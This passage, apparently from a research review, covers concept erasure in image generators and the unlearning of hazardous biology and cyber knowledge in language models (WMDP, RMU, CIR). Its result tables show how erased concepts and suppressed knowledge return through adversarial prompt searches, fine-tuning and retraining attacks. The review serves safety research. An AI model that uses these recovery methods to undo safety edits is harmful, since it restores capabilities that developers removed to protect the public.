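|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4 | 71 | 27 | 43 | 22 | 75 |
| ESD-x | 4 | 66 | 21 | 38 | 31 | 71 |
| RECE | 4 | 58 | 7 | 37 | 13 | 72 |
| ESD-u | 1 | 32 | 17 | 33 | 28 | 70 |
| Task vector | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 60 |
| STEREO | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 53 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 52 |

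The methods differ by no more than about four points when the prompt names the object, but they range from 1 to 71 per cent under the embedding search. The three methods that best resist the search also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, so they may resist it partly because the model draws everything less well.

A method that resists one probe can still fail another. RECE resisted the prompt search well, but not the probe that gives the model an unfinished image to complete. With STEREO, the erased object appeared in 3 per cent of images when the unedited model had done 5 steps, and in 21 per cent when it had done 10. Added randomness can also bring back an erased object without a special probe. With a standard sampler that adds noise at each step, models edited with ESD or UCE drew the erased object in 13 to 20 per cent of images.

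The probes that fill in a missing part of a picture are harder to interpret because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had left in place. It found the object in 62 to 69 per cent of the edited models' completed pictures, compared with 78 per cent for the unedited model. Examples are more informative here, since the model edited with a task vector still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although it had resisted the input searches.

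The images that edited models produced in place of the target fit the distinction between avoidance and destruction. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD produced varied images, as would be expected from its training towards the unconditional prediction. The distinction isn't clean, though, since task vectors and STEREO look like destruction under some probes and avoidance under others.

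These results rank methods, not concepts. The classifier scores cover only objects, and a single average similarity score combines the style and object results. Lu and colleagues didn't test violence or other abstract ideas.

Results from prompt searches can be compared across kinds of concept. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on nudity, using prompts that always produced it in the unedited model. After ESD, ordinary prompts still produced nudity 20 per cent of the time and adversarial ones 76 per cent, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for objects. After AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, such prompts still produced nudity 65 per cent of the time. In the earlier benchmark by Moon and colleagues, a different adversarial test produced erased celebrities less than 5 per cent of the time.

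However, nudity's high adversarial rate fell to 26 per cent for ESD and 6 per cent for AdvUnlearn when Li and colleagues changed what the edit trains the model towards. They found that the original ESD edit was weak because erasing "nudity" changed the model's noise predictions for "naked" too, but hardly changed them for "sexual" or "erotic". Steering away from the word "nudity" during generation had a broader effect, removing most of the explicit images for related words in tests by Chen and colleagues.

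### Return by accident

An erased concept can return without anyone attacking the model. Developers and users routinely fine-tune open models on new pictures, and in *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects an earlier erasure. They call the concept's return "concept resurgence".

They erased four kinds of target from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained each edited model on harmless material from the same domain. After erasing 100 celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. After erasing Iron Man, they used characters such as Gandalf and Daffy Duck, and after erasing cars, ships and birds, they used things like trout, bees and oak trees. For unsafe content (violence, hate, self-harm and harassment), they used prompts whose pictures the Q16 classifier had never flagged. The table shows the target rate before and after this training,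 in per cent. SDD is a method similar to ESD.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 | 65 → 67 |
| MACE | 4 → 39 | 10 → 27 | 5 → 3 | 28 → 32 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69 | 0 → 37 | 0 → 100 | 32 → 88 |
| Scissorhands | 8 → 89 | 0 → 13 | 40 → 100 | 40 → 85 |
| SalUn | 36 → 94 | 0 → 10 | 83 → 91 | 84 → 87 |
| ESD | 14 → 95 | 0 → 10 | 19 → 99 | 55 → 84 |
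| SDD | 56 → 97 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 36 | |

The last cell is empty because SDD left the model unable to draw anything usable.

EraseDiff gives the clearest comparison, because it had removed the celebrities, Iron Man and the objects almost completely. The objects came back in full, the celebrities in about two-thirds of images and Iron Man in about a third. But Iron Man is only one character, tested with five prompts. The new training may also have had less in common with the target in his case, since training on ten human faces probably helps a model draw another face more than training on Daffy Duck helps it draw a man in armour.

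The celebrity task involved 100 targets and the character task only one. This difference could explain much of ESD's 95 per cent for celebrities, because when Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the number of targets, resurgence under ESD rose sharply with the number. The other six methods showed no such rise, so the number of targets could not explain the difference between celebrities and Iron Man under EraseDiff.

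Very little training can bring back an erased concept. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, 20 training steps restored some of the model's ability to generate them. Erased objects also appeared in response to prompts for other things. One model edited with MACE and then fine-tuned generated a car, an erased object, when prompted for an aeroplane. ESD, UCE and SDD had the same fault on at least one object task, but EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands did not, although they were otherwise very fragile.

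UCE's erasure of celebrities survived training of every weight in the model, with rates still below 1 per cent, yet UCE did worst of all under the embedding search. This is probably because UCE redirects one name inside cross-attention, and training on new pictures captioned with other names does not require the model to undo that. The face can remain in the rest of the network, so resistance to further training is poor evidence of removal. UCE's stability on unsafe content is even weaker evidence, because UCE had removed so little of it to begin with.

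### Why unrelated training restores a concept

Oddly, pictures of trout and bees can bring back the erased concept of cars. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this effect in networks small enough to interpret. Each two-layer network learned to detect whether at least one of several conditions held, such as inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all being on. Each condition, called a clause, represents a concept, and the first layer's weights show directly how the network encodes it.

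The team erased a target clause using gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. The first two methods start from the trained network, while distillation trains a new network to imitate it, using only examples of the other clauses. After each erasure, the team trained the network for up to 60 steps on clauses other than the target. They counted the target as recovered if the network again detected it in 80 per cent of the cases where it held.

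| Erasure method | Recovered, clauses with separate inputs | Recovered, clauses with shared inputs | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% | about 0 |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% | about 0 |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% | about 1 |

The distance is zero when the weights for a clause point the same way as before erasure, and one when they are perpendicular. Gradient ascent and task vectors had suppressed the clause with tiny changes that left its encoding almost intact. Sharing inputs made recovery more common and faster. For task vectors, the median fell from 14 steps to 6. Entanglement thus makes a concept harder to erase cleanly and easier to bring back.

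Recovery could still have been a matter of luck, if almost any disturbance is enough to undo so slight an edit. To check, Kodama and colleagues took the weights for each clause in each neuron and compared two changes. Let $d_0$ be the difference between the erased and the original weights, $d_f$ the change that the later training made, and $d_f^{\parallel}$ the part of $d_f$ that lies along $d_0$. They measured

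$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}$$

After erasure with task vectors, the average ratio was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every setting. The vectors have only four to eight entries, so a random change would score about 0.3 to 0.4. Training on other clauses therefore moved the weights along nearly the same line as the erasure, even when the clauses shared no inputs. The ratio doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement, but the clause came back, which suggests that the movement was backward.

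Distillation behaved much more like removal. Even when the later training included the target clause among the others, the network did not recover it within 60 steps. It recovered the clause only when trained on that clause alone, which took a median of 17 steps. We don't know whether any of this holds for large models, and distilling an image generator from scratch would give up the main advantage of editing, which is that it needs little compute.

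The effect also occurs outside toy networks. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn particular pictures until accuracy on them fell to around 50 per cent. Training on only the retained pictures then raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to nearly 100 per cent. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* suggests that classifiers might be so easy to restore because many unlearning methods mainly misalign the last layer's features with the part that assigns the labels.

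Suriyakumar and colleagues also give a mathematical account, for a simplified diffusion model in which a single matrix predicts the noise. Let $C$ be the directions that belong to the erased concept, $P_C$ the projection onto them and $\mathcal L_t$ the loss at timestep $t$ of the new training. They derive the bound

$$\|P_C\nabla\mathcal L_t\|\ge 2\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left side is how strongly new training pushes on the erased directions, and $\gamma$ measures how far those directions overlap with the ones that the new pictures train. The team conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. The bound is weaker than that, because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap of any training direction. If even one direction has no overlap with the concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound does not guarantee any resurgence. The proof also assumes that the erasure was complete, so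 it describes how a model could relearn a concept through shared features, whereas the toy networks show an old encoding coming back.

### Golf balls and Van Goghs

Two studies followed the return of particular concepts step by step. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, trained edited models in ten rounds of 50 pictures each. For a golf ball, the subjects ran from golf clubs to piano keyboards, and a classifier screened out any picture with a golf ball in it. A concept counted as revived once a classifier found it in at least 30 per cent of images and the CLIP score was within 0.02 of the unedited model's. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives these classifier rates for ESD, in per cent:

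| Target | Unedited | After erasure | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | Revived in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 18 | 91 | 100 | 2 |
| Nudity | 95 | 24 | 76 | 73 | 2 |
| Lionel Messi | 71 | 8 | 52 | 55 | 3 |
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 | 34 | 54 | 4 |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 | 29 | 44 | 5 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 | 22 | 39 | 8 |
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 | 39 | 54 | 8 |
| Angelina Jolie | 92 | 8 | 56 | 52 | 10 |

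The round at which a concept counts as revived depends heavily on the CLIP threshold. The classifier found Jolie in 56 per cent of images after four rounds, but her CLIP score didn't reach the threshold until the tenth. The same criterion misses the return of nudity with other methods. Detections rose from 16 to 70 per cent after MACE and from 0 to 61 per cent after Receler, yet both models count as robust because their CLIP scores stayed low. Detections are the better measure for someone who wants no explicit pictures.

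George and colleagues didn't count how often each celebrity appears in the training data, so these results can't show whether the faces of more famous celebrities return more easily.

The later study, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), used the same base model and thresholds and a similar series of rounds. After erasure with ESD-u, the golf ball came back with only 50 training images, while Van Gogh's style needed about 300. The table shows the round in which each concept came back in the two studies. A blank means that the study didn't test the combination.

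| Method | Golf ball, 2025 | Van Gogh, 2025 | Golf ball, 2026 | Van Gogh, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| ESD-x | | | 4 | never |
| UCE | never | not erased | not erased | never |
| Receler | never | never | never | never |
| SalUn | 3 | 1 | | |

Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network stores each concept. They argue that a style consists of correlations across many parts of the network, and training has to reactivate many of them at once to restore it. An object is stored more compactly, so fewer weights need to change to bring it back.

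Aladawi and colleagues didn't measure how either concept is stored, and relied instead on earlier research into transferring styles between pictures. The 2025 results give the idea little support. Under ESD-u, the gap was one round, compared with five in the later study. Under SalUn, the style came back first, although SalUn had also erased it less thoroughly, leaving it in 15 per cent of images. Other research is divided on whether styles are stored more widely than objects. In the 2025 study, two objects, the dog and the golf ball, also differed by more rounds than the golf ball and Van Gogh did. Aladawi and colleagues tested only one object and one style, so they couldn't tell whether the difference they found was between objects and styles in general or only between those two concepts.

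UCE's conflicting results are a reason to be cautious about such small comparisons. George and colleagues (2025) found that it permanently erased the golf ball but not Van Gogh, while Aladawi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. George and colleagues redirected the golf ball to "outdoor activity", and Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE's settings caused their failure to erase it.

There is better evidence that the choice of weights matters. Switching from ESD-u to ESD-x delayed the golf ball's return from the first round to the fourth and stopped Van Gogh from returning at all. ESD-u edits the layers outside cross-attention, and Aladawi and colleagues say these are the layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise found that editing cross-attention limited resurgence after ESD the most. But under the embedding search, an erased object returned twice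 as often with ESD-x as with ESD-u, so the edit that survives training better is easier to bypass with an unusual input.

Aladawi and colleagues also tried to harden the edited models. Their method continues training but blocks any change along directions used by a chosen set of similar concepts. Using objects that look like a golf ball (pearls, marbles, eggs) delayed the golf ball's revival from the first round to the fourth. Using other sports balls delayed it only to the second, so shared appearance mattered more than shared category. Van Gogh's style no longer reached their 30 per cent threshold for revival, though it peaked close to it, at 28.6 per cent. By contrast, Meta-Unlearning, a defence that simulates later training in advance, stopped the golf ball's revival completely but let Van Gogh's style return in the seventh round.

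### Probing the network's features

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared more concepts by intervening inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder to find about 30 features that respond to the target in the original model and respond less after erasure. They then added the original response back while the edited model generated an image, without changing its weights or the prompt. As a control, they did the same with random features. They counted a concept as recovered if its detection rate was at least 20 points above the control's.

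They tried six erasure methods on 13 concepts, and 67 combinations were suitable for testing. The last two columns give average detection rates in per cent. The "dense" direction is the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the target, calculated without selecting features.

| Kind of concept | Combinations | Recovered | Rate, selected features | Rate, dense direction |
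|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 | 68 | 20 |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 | 66 | 18 |
| Characters and a logo | 20 | 9 | 17 | 4 |
| Styles | 19 | 5 | 24 | 37 |

All five recovered styles were Seurat's, whose dots may be easy to mistake for pointillism in general. Selected features didn't bring back Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but the dense direction restored their brushwork. So the low count for styles is partly due to the probe. These results also give some support to Aladawi and colleagues' explanation, since a few features were enough for most objects while styles needed a broader signal. Xiahou and colleagues' feature counts suggested the opposite.

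The probe recovered every object except a cat and a fire hydrant erased with ESD-u. The golf ball erased with the same method had returned quickly in training.

The totals are optimistic because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene in each test and counted the better result, and because they had already used the test scenes while developing the method. When they fixed everything in advance and made new pictures for a cat erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15 per cent), compared with 76 per cent before and none with random features. A trial on FLUX with a spaniel gave 11 detections in 48 pictures, against 8 for the control. Some detections were only of cat fur.

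A more serious problem with treating the result as proof of leftover knowledge is that the added signal comes from the original model. That signal could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so the probe may be supplying part of what it appears to find. Still, a model that can turn a few dozen feature values into a recognisable bicycle must have kept much of its ability to draw one.

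The last table compares how easily concepts are removed with how easily they return. The adversarial figures for celebrities come from a different test than those for objects and nudity, and the amount of further training varies between results, so only large differences between rows are informative. The column for further training gives target rates for everything except styles. Cells are empty where these studies have no usable result.

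| Kind of concept | Removal when the prompt names it | Return under adversarial prompts | Return after ordinary further training | Recovered by feature probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Easy | Under 5% | 39–97% with six of seven methods, under 1% with UCE | |
| Characters | Usually easy | | 0–37% (Iron Man) | 8 of 15 |
| Logos | Moderate | | | 1 of 5 |
| Styles | Usually easy, harder with detailed prompts | | From never to the first round, depending on the method | 5 of 19 |
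| Objects | Depends on the method and substitute | 4–27% | 91–100% with four of seven methods, 3% with UCE and MACE | 21 of 23 |
| Nudity | Depends on the method and detector | 65–76% with ESD and AdvUnlearn | 61–94% | 5 of 5 |
| Violence, hate, self-harm and harassment | Hard | | 32–88%, often from a high starting rate | |

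## Removing dangerous knowledge from trained language models

Knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems, is hard to erase by most of the measures discussed so far. Like violence, it is broad, and no single name covers it. Most of it is ordinary science or programming, so it overlaps heavily with what a model should keep. Models also learn it in pretraining, which makes it harder to remove cleanly. Specialised hazardous facts are probably rare in the training text, which may make them a little easier to erase, but the general science behind them is common. A model may also be able to work out part of what it has lost from what it still knows.

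### The WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the test that most of this research uses. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To write the questions, academics and consultants first described how an attacker might use a language model, then asked what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

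Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would spread it, so the questions cover its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge. The hope is that removing these will also remove the more dangerous material. Li and colleagues tested this on a private set of more sensitive biology questions, and their method worked there too.

If a model that hasn't undergone unlearning scores 25 per cent on a four-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the same as guessing, it probably doesn't know enough to help an attacker. A high score is less informative, because a model can know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. A low score after unlearning is also ambiguous, because the knowledge may have been suppressed rather than removed.

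Some of the questions are also harmless. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated 128 of the cyber questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. One of these asks which command changes a file's permissions. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge would answer the other 108 at chance and these 20 as well as before. If it started at 58 per cent, its score would be

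$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx0.30$$

An edit that brings such a model down to 25 per cent has therefore probably removed too much.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the three methods in the controlled study of entanglement. RMU adjusts the model's activations at one chosen layer. Let $h(t)$ be the edited model's activation for token $t$ and $h_0(t)$ the original model's. Let $u$ be a random direction, chosen once and then fixed, and $c$ a number that sets how large the disturbance is. For a hazardous text $x_f$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, with $L_f$ and $L_r$ tokens, RMU minimises the average of

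$$\frac1{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\|h(t)-c\,u\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\|h(t)-h_0(t)\|^2$$

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector, which later layers have trouble processing. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

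Li and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub passages about offensive security as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as ordinary text, but RMU worked better when the two kinds of text were clearly different. Harmless text from the same field as the hazardous text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget, as one would expect if the two overlap.

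The table shows the percentage accuracy of three open models before and after RMU. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. None brought biology below 43 per cent, and each lowered MMLU by at least 6.9 points.

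Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the edited model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got past the original Yi-34B's refusals within 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the edited model after 2,500. However, that search covered just one question from each domain. Further training on cybersecurity text also restored the model's score. The team acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers.

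*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that removing the noise RMU adds made the model coherent again on hazardous topics and restored much of its knowledge, but not all. RMU therefore seems to have a deeper effect that remains after the noise is removed.

A model can score near chance on a test of dangerous knowledge even when its weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations while it runs, which lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent and its MMLU score by less than one point. The method did slightly better than RMU on the cyber score, even though all the knowledge must still be in the model.

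### Biology, cyber and chemistry

After RMU, models score lower on cyber than on biology, but they also started lower on cyber. A fairer comparison is the share of knowledge removed, calculated as the drop in score divided by the starting score minus the 25 points that guessing would earn. By this measure, RMU removed 82 to 89 per cent of the biology knowledge and 79 to 84 per cent of the cyber knowledge, so the two were about equally easy to suppress. With the older methods, which subject was easier to suppress depended on the method. On Zephyr-7B, SCRUB removed 51 per cent of biology and 25 per cent of cyber, while SSD removed 35 per cent of biology and 47 per cent of cyber.

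Chemistry is largely missing from the comparison. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure hazard but didn't try to remove the knowledge they tested, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions in the first release tested general knowledge of the materials. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) includes chemistry and reports accuracy close to chance across the hazardous subjects, but one method's overall result isn't enough to determine whether chemistry is harder to remove than the others.

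Neighbouring subjects suffered much more than the small drop in MMLU suggests. These are the results for an earlier version of RMU, again in per cent:

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Hazardous chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 → 40.5 | 54.4 → 50.2 |

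The edit removed knowledge of introductory virology about as thoroughly as the hazardous biology it targeted. Both models retained more of their score on computer security.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues expect biology to be a better candidate for unlearning than security, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has few defensive uses, while most security knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. That may be true of the subjects themselves, but RMU didn't separate hazardous biology from ordinary virology.

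The team also tried unlearning harmless subjects, and this too damaged some closely related ones. Removing law cut accuracy on law from 56.7 to 22.9 per cent, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, from 71.3 to 32.4. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics from 45.6 to 36.8. Removing physics hardly affected mathematics, which went from 34.6 to 33.5, but the mathematics score was less than ten points above chance to begin with.

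Part of the damage may come from single words. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work by Dang and colleagues in which words from the forget set acted like triggers, so the edited model gave a worse answer when one of them appeared in a harmless question. This could affect virology students, who use many of the same words as attackers.

Protecting related harmless knowledge more strictly can make the edit fail. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) introduces Adaptive RMU, which scales the disturbance to the size of the original activations. The researchers tested it on Zephyr-7B, using the harmless biology and computing texts as the retain set and varying which layer they edited. Of layers 3 to 16, only editing layer 6 or 10 brought the hazardous biology score below 30 per cent. Editing layer 8 brought it to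 49.9 per cent, and editing any of the others left it above 60. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the many phrases that the forget and retain texts share.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also found large differences between models. It scores hazardous questions, harmless questions from the same field and general questions separately. After Adaptive RMU, two Llama models scored 26 to 27 per cent on hazardous biology and 47.5 on harmless biology. Zephyr-7B still scored 63.9 on hazardous biology, about the same as the unedited model in the original tests, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored 74.5. On harmless cyber questions, one of the Llama models scored 15 per cent, which is below chance. That is a poor result for questions the model should be able to answer, although there may have been only 20 of them, since all the scores for those questions are multiples of five.

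### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a little training brings knowledge back, the training may have revealed it or simply taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They start with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost that fact, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model from a world where the answer was 1949. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the answer, the mutual information between weights and answer must be zero:

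$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0$$

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the test estimates it:

1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining never mentioned.

Retraining can't teach the model the facts in the last group, so if it correctly answers questions about them again, those facts must still have been in the weights.

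Deeb and Roger used dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

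For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained facts by no more than 5 per cent. This slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 52.8 per cent, which is still 79 per cent of the original model's margin above chance.

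Overlap with other knowledge can't be the main reason for this failure. Overlap makes facts harder to remove when an edit has to protect that other knowledge, because the edit then can't change much. But Deeb and Roger dropped that constraint in their test on the dates. They made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained facts fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

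The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for two of the methods but stayed high for RMU. This fits the gap that Chew and colleagues later found between invented and real knowledge.

The test can prove that knowledge remains, but not that it is gone. An edit might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some of them wouldn't help with the rest. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays and kept others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent, so the test works against at least one selective form of hiding. The test can't be used for a skill such as programming, because practice on some tasks actually teaches the others.

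### Methods meant to last

Later experiments mostly confirm the result. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on hazardous biology, and none prevented a model from relearning it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites Łucki and colleagues, who similarly found existing unlearning methods about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training.

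Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. They recorded a model's activations on the text to be forgotten and sorted the directions in which these varied from most to least variation. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and these carry features that many texts share. Unlearning mainly changed those directions, and retraining often undid more than 90 per cent of the change in them. Their simplified theory gives the share recovered in direction $k$ as

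$$1-e^{-a\sigma_k^2T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $T$ the number of retraining steps and $a$ a constant. Suppose that $a\sigma_k^2T=3$ for a dominant direction. Retraining then recovers 95 per cent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining recovers 3 per cent.

This suggests aiming the edit at the minor directions, which carry the information specific to a fact. The team's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. It can be combined with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes common directions from each weight update. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which introduced CIR, reports more than 30 times the robustness of earlier methods.

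Xiao and colleagues applied Deeb and Roger's test to both, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. MLP Breaking is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions. The table shows percentage accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining on other facts.

| Method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU (biology edit, cyber edit) |
|---|---|---|---|
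| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 45.5, 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 58.7, 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 64.8, 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.5, 64.7 |

The last row shows a large improvement. After retraining, the model scores close to chance on biology and not far above it on cyber, and it has lost almost nothing on MMLU. Most of the gain comes from CIR, since adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the cyber score after retraining only from 54.6 to 53.9. The researchers emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 to 5.7 points for cyber. But half of that narrowing came from a higher score before retraining, and the score after retraining fell by 5.6 points.

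Cyber knowledge also came back more readily than biology knowledge. In all eight combinations of methods in the main results, retraining restored a larger share of the above-chance score for cyber. Some of this apparent recovery may be better guessing, because of how the cyber questions were written. The CIR paper reports that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the cyber questions that a model got right only after retraining, compared with 14 per cent of the rest.

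Another new approach makes it harder for retraining to move the weights back. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used NPO to unlearn hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, which lowered accuracy to 26 per cent. Retraining on a few dozen examples raised it to 63 per cent, about the same as the unedited model. With the paper's protection added, accuracy after retraining was only 36 per cent. Unlike Deeb and Roger's design, this one can't distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning, because the retraining material covered the same subject as the test.

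These results come from small models and limited attacks. Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests on two other model families, but only at 8 and 9 billion parameters, and they focused on retraining, leaving adversarial prompts largely for later work. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses RMU as a baseline and reports lower accuracy on hazardous knowledge for Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. The CIR paper estimates that real safety in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and notes that existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material.

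### Knowledge a model can work out again

Even perfectly removing a list of dangerous facts might not remove a dangerous capability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, which is a particular fact or pattern, from capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that no longer knows a security exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts that are each harmless and useful.

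They rank removal tasks by difficulty. Removing the effect of particular training examples is easiest, and removing general knowledge spread over many examples is harder. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some settings is harder still, as are capabilities that can't be traced to particular examples. WMDP tests a task in the middle of this ranking, but the developer's main concern is the hardest tasks. Removal can also weaken a model's safeguards, since a model without knowledge of security flaws can't recognise and avoid them in the code it writes.

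The argument is plausible, but Barez and colleagues provide little data on how often a model rebuilds a dangerous capability this way. Removal may still help, because working something out takes more steps than recalling it, and each step can go wrong. This protection should weaken as models get better at reasoning, even if the unlearning works equally well.

The closest experiments concern simple facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses family relations. Suppose a model forgets that Ann is Cara's grandmother but still knows that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's father. It can then deduce the forgotten fact. The paper calls this superficial unlearning. Let $K$ be everything the model knew and $R$ the set of facts that the edit removed. Unlearning is deep only if the target $k$ can't be deduced from what remains:

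$$k\notin\text{closure}(K\setminus R)$$

The closure contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. The ideal edit meets this condition and removes as little else as possible.

The more ways a model can deduce a fact, the more of its other knowledge an edit has to remove to erase that fact. If a fact follows from five separate pairs of other facts, the edit has to remove the target and at least one fact from each pair, for a total of at least six. Each of the other five may be something the model should keep. Measurements of activations could miss this kind of entanglement, because two facts can be logically connected even if the network stores them separately.

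*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) introduces an automated method that searches for chains of reasoning leading to the target fact, arranges the supporting facts in a network and finds a small set whose removal breaks every chain it found. Unlearning that set gave much deeper forgetting than unlearning the target alone, and the model stayed useful. This supports the claim that models can rebuild forgotten facts, and it suggests that developers can sometimes prevent it. But a chain of explicit facts is much easier to map than the many ways of combining laboratory methods or programming skills, and a model could still recover the target through a chain that the search missed.

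Deeb and Roger's test is designed to use facts that can't be guessed from one another, so it doesn't measure whether a model can deduce removed knowledge from what it still knows. A method could pass the test perfectly and still leave a model that can make such deductions.

### Where the comparison with images fails

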